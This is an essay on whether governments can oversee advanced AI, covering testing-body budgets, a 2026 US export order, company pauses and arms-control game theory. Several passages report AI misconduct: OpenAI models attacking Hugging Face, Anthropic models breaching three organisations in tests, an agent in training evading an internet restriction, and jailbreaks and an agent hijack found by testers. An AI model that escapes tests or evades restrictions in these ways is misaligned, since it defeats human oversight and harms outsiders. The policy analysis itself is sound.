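Supervisors had to approve banks' risk models but could not check them thoroughly. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England said in 2012 that the number of calculations a large bank needed had grown from single figures to several million. In June 2007 the British regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, which then announced a higher dividend. In September its customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The bank had run out of short-term funding, so its risk models did not directly cause the collapse, but the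 regulator had agreed only weeks before that it could hold less capital.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested whether banks had skewed their models by studying German banks that moved some loans to the new system while keeping others under the old rules. Borrowers defaulted on loans under the new system more often than the models had predicted, and the researchers found no such underestimate for the other loans. The banks had also charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safe, which suggests that they knew the true risk and reported a lower one.

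Regulators in other industries could also compare what a company reports with how it spends its money. If an AI company told officials that a model was harmless but spent heavily to keep it on isolated computers, the officials would have good reason to ask why.

Later reforms made supervisors less dependent on banks' own models. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, compared how 32 large banks rated the risk of similar loans. The differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10 per cent to as little as 8 or as much as 12. In 2017 the committee agreed that a bank's models could not reduce its total risk-weighted loans below 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard formula. Supervisors can apply this floor without understanding every model, though it penalises banks whose low estimates are correct.

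### Budgets and staff for testing AI

The bodies that examine advanced AI are small and new. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff, early access to leading models, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, October 2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute, almost two years of its present budget.

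The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that this budget had not changed for three years. A bill in Congress would double the budget to $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million.

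The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says that Collin Burns left within a week of taking office, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, a leading AI company then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, a former science official, resigned after three months. A government that rejects people for having worked at an AI company will have few experts to choose from.

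In the European Union, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts of the unit in July 2026 were slightly lower, at 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The unit is about as large as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, but it has to oversee several companies. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was due to gain 38 more people.

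Recruitment has been slow in Brussels too. The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, tportal reports. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds of hiring, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

The Commission has also appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists for two-year terms, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports. The panel, which first met in person on 23 November 2026, can alert the AI Office to serious risks. It has helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped from tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its members are part-time advisers, so the Commission still needs full-time staff who can check the companies' answers.

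All these budgets are tiny compared with the companies' budgets. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, nearly 60 times the British institute's annual budget and 500 times the American centre's. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, although only part of that concerned AI.

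Comparing budgets exaggerates the problem, because checking a product usually costs much less than developing it. A laboratory can crash-test a car without being able to build one. But testers must be able to find dangers that the company missed or kept quiet about.

### What the government testers found

The record so far is encouraging. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that took over the AI itself could control the computer remotely and pose as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

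The British institute has also published results that no single company could have produced. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards, in every system it tested. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. One for biological misuse took about 10 minutes to find in one model and over 7 hours in another released six months later. Companies could learn from each other through that comparison, much as airlines do through NASA's reports. However, the institute did not name the two models, so the public could not tell which company had the weaker safeguards.

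The institute is small, so it has to choose which dangers to look for, and it can't stop a release. Anneliese Dodds, a Member of Parliament quoted by Westminster Brief, complained that its pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

The testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government speaker in the House of Lords said that the institute gets early access because developers respect it. An institute that embarrassed a company might therefore lose its access. A Bloomberg columnist in Mint notes that the companies cooperate voluntarily and that the staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. This doesn't prove capture, but it would be a warning sign if findings became milder or disappeared after a company objected.

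The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. According to AP, the White House has asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of the president's offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that the administration plans to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Without publication, outsiders can't tell whether either is happening. Computer Weekly reports that Britain is also moving its institute closer to the head of government, into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Publication will therefore matter there too.

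### Paying for independent experts

The most direct remedy is higher pay. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Britain has exempted its institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. Even so, many of its staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint, so interesting work and early access to models must attract them too.

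Higher pay also uses up a small budget quickly. If each expert cost $400,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Higher pay doesn't stop officials from hoping for a job at a company they inspect, either. A waiting period before they can take such a job would reduce the temptation but would deter some good applicants.

Fellowships bring in experts more cheaply by placing them in government for about a year. Critics quoted by Transformer say these programs too often have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports the fellowships but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire people itself.

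Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a board of legislators from both parties. It cost $22 million a year by the time Congress closed it in 1995, during a drive for smaller government led by Newt Gingrich.

Its work on missile defence shows why independent experts are useful. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote in a paper for the office that a perfect or near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon, which was asking for billions of dollars to develop one, demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office asked outside experts to review it, and they supported Carter.

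Critics fairly complained that the old office's full reports often took more than a year. That could be too slow for AI, but studies can be done faster. Germany's parliament, which kept its own technology office, had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release. In the United States, a team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has taken on part of the old office's job and grown from 49 staff to over 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the old office, thinks a modern version would cost close to $100 million a year.

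A technology office mainly helps legislators ask better questions. It can't see inside a company unless the company lets it, so it would do little about the asymmetry that Fist and colleagues describe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. These evaluators could see experiments, internal messages and unreleased models, which matters because dangerous tests can happen long before a release. AP points out that the companies can still limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

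The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of this dependence. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report on the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said that they had worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and with $400,000 of AI model credits from OpenAI itself. He thought basic questions remained open about how far the attack had reached into OpenAI's own systems. The credits don't show that anyone softened the findings, but air crash investigators would not normally rely on the manufacturer to decide what they could examine.

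The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a stronger version, keeping its own inspectors based at nuclear power plants. The commission chooses them and normally moves them to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to plant staff.

But evaluators who work inside a company may not stay independent of it. After the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose examiners worked inside large banks. He reported in 2009 that they were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. Rotating evaluators, publishing their reports and giving them a separate employer would all help, but each has a drawback. For example, an evaluator who moves to a new company every two years will spend much of that time learning how the company works.

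Britain is also trying something closer to accident investigation. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the country's 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. For the unit to work as well as air crash investigation, companies would have to preserve their logs, and the unit would have to publish what it learned.

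### Using AI to do the regulator's work

A small agency could also use AI to read companies' documents, search logs and run tests. Caputo thinks this is reasonable if officials borrow safeguards from administrative law. They would give the AI a specific task, require it to explain its decisions, let the public comment and make the final decision on serious questions themselves. For example, an AI might recommend how dangerous a model must be before it needs thorough testing, and an accountable official would accept or reject the recommendation. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. One difficulty is that an AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

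The most capable AI also comes from the companies that the agency is supposed to oversee. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, about three times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. This isn't improper, because the laboratory will study biological threats and won't regulate either company. A similar gift would put a regulator in a much more awkward position, because the company it regulates could withdraw it.

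Even without a gift, the regulator's AI could share the blind spots of the system it is checking. Suppose a company's own checks miss 10 per cent of serious faults and the regulator's AI also misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of the faults will get past both. If both use the same underlying model and miss the same faults, 10 per cent will get past both.

A regulator could reduce this risk by using a rival company's model or one it can run on its own computers. It could also plant known faults in the material and count how many the AI finds. If the AI found 45 of 50, officials could estimate its reliability without relying on the developer's claims, though only for the kinds of fault they had planted.

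## Authority, political will and enforcement

A regulator whose AI finds 45 of 50 planted faults still needs the legal power to order a repair, and politicians who will let it use that power. Many governments lack one or the other. Those that have both may carry out decisions too slowly for them to have much effect.

### Why governments don't act on what they know

A veto point is a stage where someone can stop a decision. An American bill normally has to pass committees and floor votes in both the House and the Senate, then get the president's signature. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and a court may strike down the law afterwards. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more people can block a change and as their views move further apart.

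Veto points make existing rules harder to change. They tend to keep restrictions in place where builders need permission, as with nuclear power. A new technology usually starts with few specific rules, so veto points tend to protect its makers from new restrictions.

They also make lobbying cheaper for opponents, who need to win at only one stage. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and save 300 million people $10 each. The rule would save $3 billion and cost $1 billion, but only the companies would have a good reason to hire lobbyists. Lobbyists do sometimes give legislators true and useful information about how a rule would work.

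Officials may also want to act but lack the legal power, as the Surgeon General did with leaded petrol. They can stretch an old law to cover the new problem, but a court may not accept that interpretation.

A lack of political will is harder to identify, because officials who don't want to act rarely admit it, but what happens after a shock can reveal it. In 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten American drug regulation had been weakened and seemed likely to achieve little. That summer newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad, and by October Congress had passed a strong law without a single vote against it. Congress had the authority to pass such a law before the disaster. The law didn't match the disaster very well, since its main new requirement was proof that drugs work, and an American official had already kept thalidomide off the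 market under the old rules.

### Decisions that get lost in delivery

Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, argued in *Recoding America* (2023) that American governments often can't deliver what legislators have voted for. She blamed procedures that have piled up over decades and that nobody has the job of removing.

In 2020 she helped lead a team that California's governor sent to rescue the state's unemployment agency, which had a huge backlog of claims. The rules were so complicated that an employee who had worked there for 17 years still called himself the new guy, and only people with even longer experience could handle the hardest claims. The agency had hired thousands of extra staff, but they slowed the work down at first because experienced staff had to train them. More money from the legislature would therefore have achieved less than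 legislators hoped.

Another of her examples is the software that controls GPS satellites. The contractor had to include a component that slowed a simple data transfer, because officials believed the law required it. In her account, Congress had only asked agencies to plan their computer systems coherently, but successive layers of guidance turned that request into a technical requirement.

Pahlka wants the people who will deliver a policy to help design it, and to test it on a small scale first. One objection is that many procedures exist for good reasons. Competitive tendering makes it harder to give contracts to friends, and public consultation lets people point out mistakes.

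AI regulation could run into the same problem. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA), America's main codebreaking agency, examine powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and if it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through without finishing its reviews.

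### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves and listen in.

The NSA had more expertise in encryption than almost anyone, and the White House and the FBI badly wanted the plan to work. But no American law restricted the use of encryption at home, so the government couldn't make anyone buy the chip. It relied instead on its own purchases and on export controls, which treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of up to 40 bits, and a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess. Officials hoped that companies would want to sell one product worldwide and would accept government access in exchange for permission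 to export strong encryption.

Few customers, especially foreign ones, wanted a telephone that the government could listen to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could block the government's access and still use the encryption. A 16-bit check was supposed to prevent this, but a computer could get past it in under an hour by trying random values.

Software was also easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann wrote a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and others soon spread it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters later exported the program legally as a printed book, which volunteers overseas scanned back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, so the controls were mainly costing American companies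 sales.

Congress could neither tighten the controls on encryption exports nor repeal them. In 1997 five House committees produced conflicting versions of a bill to relax the controls. One version would have required encryption products sold in the United States to allow government access, as the FBI wanted. No version reached a vote of the full House. In January 2000 the administration gave way and let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single review.

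The policy failed in its stated aim of preserving police access as encryption spread. Intelligence agencies may have viewed it more favorably, because ordinary software outside the United States used weak encryption for most of the 1990s. But the policy also did lasting damage to security. As late as 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

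The government had the expertise and the will but never controlled a point through which all strong encryption had to pass. Advanced AI had several such points in 2026, since a handful of companies ran the most capable models on their own computers. A model published for anyone to copy is much more like PGP.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI company

Most countries have to govern AI models that companies build in other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union but excluding the United States and China. It identifies 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, nearly four-fifths of which existed before they had that role.

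The researchers classed only nine of the 144 as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, including the British, Canadian and German safety institutes, have no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

The study also found 127 prohibitions, such as the EU's ban on scraping images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. More than half don't specify who would detect a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated company to monitor itself or don't name a monitor. Only about eight name someone other than the company. None of the nine dedicated regulators, including the AI Office, has a named duty to watch for breaches of a prohibition.

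Absolute bans, the strictest rules, were the least likely to specify a method for detecting breaches. Of 39 such bans, 27 specified none, perhaps because many are in criminal laws that leave detection to complaints and ordinary policing. Conditional bans specified a method more often, since they tend to belong to systems that already have inspectors.

This working paper records the content of documents, which may differ from what officials do. For example, the police can investigate a crime even if no clause requires them to look for it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although the sample includes no binding Japanese law. Older regulators also have useful powers. A financial supervisor needs no new law to act against a bank that misuses AI, but it can't do much about the company that built the model.

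### The American export order of June 2026

The United States doesn't have this excuse, because the leading companies are within its borders. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to such models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a critic who thought the order "drew the right map" but didn't go far enough because it wasn't binding. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) thought the scheme was less voluntary than it looked, because the government could threaten companies with export controls.

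Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department used them to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which the company had released that week, and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI.

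The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the same finding as a narrow trick that revealed minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government had presented its evidence only verbally, so outsiders had little basis for judging either account.

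The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. The rules cover the release of a technology, but a customer who types a question never sees the model's inner workings. Rozenshtein notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it.

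The order was challenged in court on 23 June. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted it within weeks, after informal negotiations. It adds that the White House had also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and dropped that restriction in the same way. The courts may therefore never settle whether the government can do this again.

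### Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

The June order concerned who could use two of Anthropic's products, so it would not have helped prevent the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Several companies then slowed down. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

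In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, after an agent in training had got around a restriction on its internet access. Reuters later reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. There is no public sign that an official ordered any of these pauses.

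### Congress, the states and the White House accord

Congress had already started work in April, when Representative Lori Trahan, who had read about Mythos, crossed the House floor to speak to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, according to her account in the Indian Express. Their draft bill, released in June, would have blocked many state AI laws for three years, and more than 200 state legislators objected to that provision. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

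Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to manage serious risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents, with duties that vary by developer size. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

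House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some members wanted to wait for the November elections, and others did not want to regulate an industry that Trump wanted to leave alone. Companies lobbied hard, and members argued over the details. By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

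Even if it had passed, the AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the summer's main problem, the Hugging Face breach. The bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system shut down. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act's power over internal use would fit such a case better, provided officials learned of the danger in time.

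States moved faster. California and New York passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors, and California will approve and oversee organisations that check AI risks. But the federal government can block a state. A similar bill in Utah passed a state House committee unopposed, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

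On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Mint describes the force's job as planning responses to threats from advanced AI, which doesn't give Clayton power over companies.

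In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump has vowed to veto bills from the new Congress, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would still need other votes:

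| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strict AI rules, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that Congress would struggle to override a veto without another shock at least as alarming as Hugging Face. He suggests that Congress could add money for AI testing to a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

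### Who caused the caution?

Process tracing gives a more complicated account than a simple timeline, which suggests that the companies became careful after the government acted in June.

| Decision | Evidence for government influence | Evidence for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos, April | It was already in a dispute with the Pentagon | It acted two months before the executive order |
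| Anthropic withdraws Fable and Mythos, June | It received a legal order and publicly disagreed with it | Almost none |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work, summer | Congress was considering new powers | Both had just had serious incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The accord was signed at almost the same time | The model had reportedly failed internal tests |

The government clearly caused the June withdrawal. Anthropic objected in public and would almost certainly have kept selling Fable without the order. The later pauses were probably due more to the companies' own alarm, since they followed incidents at those companies and applied to training and testing, which no federal rule covered. This conclusion is tentative, because a company that feared new laws might have done the same.

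A company whose model hacks someone else's computers may face lawsuits and possibly prosecution. If its lawyers recommended the pause for that reason, government deserves some of the credit, but that credit belongs to judges and to the legislators who wrote the computer crime laws decades ago. The pauses might have gone ahead as they did without the policies of 2026, but they might have been shorter if there were no courts.

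Comparing companies would help show whether fear of regulation or the incidents caused the pauses, since all six signatories of the accord dealt with the same White House. If fear of regulation caused them, Google and xAI should have paused at about the same time as OpenAI, whether or not they had had an incident. If the incidents caused them, a pause should have soon followed each incident at the company involved. The public evidence fits the second pattern better, although Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had also delayed a model over safety concerns, and companies don't have to announce a pause.

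The best evidence would be internal messages from the days before each decision. A memo from OpenAI's safety staff proposing the August pause before anyone had spoken to Washington would suggest that the company acted on its own fears. A warning from Commerce, or an insurer's threat to withdraw cover, would suggest outside pressure. Records of who decided when to resume, and what they were waiting for, would also help. Wiblin wants Congress to question company staff under oath. That could reveal some of this, though the companies could probably keep their lawyers' advice secret.

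### The episode by the four standards

Federal and state governments probably did slightly better than no institution at all. State laws required some disclosure, and the prospect of lawsuits or new rules may have lengthened the pauses. The June order's contribution is much less certain. It removed two powerful models for a few weeks, but some people had been using them to find and repair weaknesses. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, the order achieved very little.

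The government obviously falls short of a perfect institution, which would have checked how the companies isolated their tests before July.

The best feasible alternative is harder to identify, because a strong law stood little chance of passing before the election. But the government did badly by this standard, because the administration could have improved its own order without Congress. It could have published the level of danger that would trigger a ban, given the company its evidence in writing, set a date for reviewing the decision, and applied the same test to OpenAI's model, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. None of this would have been very difficult, although some of the evidence might have had to stay secret.

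It also failed the hazard-set requirement, if tolerable limits mean that AI systems don't escape from tests and attack outsiders. The size of the shortfall is unclear because nobody knows how much worse such an escape could be with a more capable model. The absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is weak evidence that the shortfall is small.

### Acting without Congress

The main argument for executive action is speed. The Commerce Department took two models off the market in an evening, while Trahan and Obernolte's bill had spent months in the House without a vote. An executive order is also easier to reverse than a law, and the government lifted this one within weeks. Officials may also have secret information they can't share with 535 members of Congress. Fukuyama, writing in the online magazine Persuasion, thought serious people in the national security agencies with serious concerns were behind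 the change in policy. But he also called the policy chaotic, because it was unclear who had the final authority to make rules for AI, or on what basis.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the June order conflicted with the rule of law because the reasons for it were secret and nobody had seen it coming. A company can't comply in advance with a standard it doesn't know. The order also looked selective. Rozenshtein says that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary, who had already been feuding with Anthropic, celebrated the order. The officials may have been right about the danger, but an unexplained decision against a company the government dislikes will look like punishment.

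Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, see this as part of a wider trend of presidents regulating the economy through foreign affairs, national security and emergency powers, because courts give them more freedom there. They argue that the results are less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary regulation. Axios calls the administration's mixture of export controls, voluntary tests and purchasing rules a "shadow AI policy".

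By late June, executives who had supported Trump's promise of deregulation were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

An emergency order seems defensible when the danger is serious and Congress can't act in time, as long as officials explain afterward what they did. They didn't explain the June order. It ended in a private negotiation, so the next company to receive a letter will know little more than Anthropic did about what the government considers too dangerous.

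### A FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another way around a slow government, through an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. It charges them fees, writes rules, inspects their business, and can fine or expel them. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

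Such a body could solve some of government testers' funding and staffing problems. It could pay technology-industry salaries from its members' fees and change its rules without waiting for Congress. Companies might also share more information with a body they had helped to create.

But FINRA is less independent of government than the proposal suggests. It enforces securities laws that Congress began passing in the 1930s, and the SEC approves its rules and supervises its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. An AI version would have no such laws to enforce and no agency supervising it. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite Better Markets, a campaign group that found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. In a 2009 review, FINRA acknowledged it had missed chances to stop Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar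 fraud, partly because staff doubted whether securities law covered the investments he sold.

The number of members also affects enforcement. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on the others or on its budget. An AI body might have only six major members. They would fund it and employ most of the experts, so its staff would find it very hard to expel any of them. A draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with legislators had a similar weakness, because companies would have paid the evaluators who checked their models. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

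The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent for a small group. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that the institute worked because the companies knew another accident at any plant could ruin them all. AI companies may feel something similar since Hugging Face. But the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant's managers made serious changes only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep on duty and ordered it to shut down in 1987.

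## Agreement between rival states

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down Peach Bottom because the plant's owners had to obey American law. Nobody can give such an order to the United States or China. A government may understand a danger and fully control its own companies, yet refuse to restrain them because it expects a rival not to restrain its own.

### Why both sides race

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each hold back a dangerous technology or race ahead with it. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them in arbitrary points, with A's points first.

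| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 10 points by racing and 8 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 3 points each, although they would have got 8 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

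A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it, but inspections can. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too, so that both end up with 3 points. On average, cheating is then worth:

10(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 10 − 7*p*

This is less than the 8 points for keeping the agreement once *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss most of it.

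The state that might be cheated also has to want the agreement, and whether inspections are good enough to persuade it depends partly on how much it would lose from undetected cheating. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats and B would get 3 points from racing instead, B should sign unless it thinks A is more than 94 per cent likely to cheat. But if undetected cheating would end B's independence, and B values that outcome at −100 points instead of 0, it should sign only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 33 per cent.

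Inspections can also do harm. If they expose military secrets worth 6 points to each side, mutual restraint is worth only 2 points, and both states will prefer to race even if the inspectors catch every violation. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict between transparency and security helps explain why arms control is so rare.

This assumes that the race is worth winning. If the technology also endangers whoever builds it, racing alone might be worth 6 points instead of 10. Each state would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and inspectors would mainly reassure them. People who disagree about whether the United States and China can agree on AI often disagree about which of these two situations the countries are in.

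### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the State Department that inspections alone could not control these weapons. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium supply and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no state would have a big head start if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

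President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. On 14 June Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had changed the consultants' plan in several ways. Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources as a first step, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

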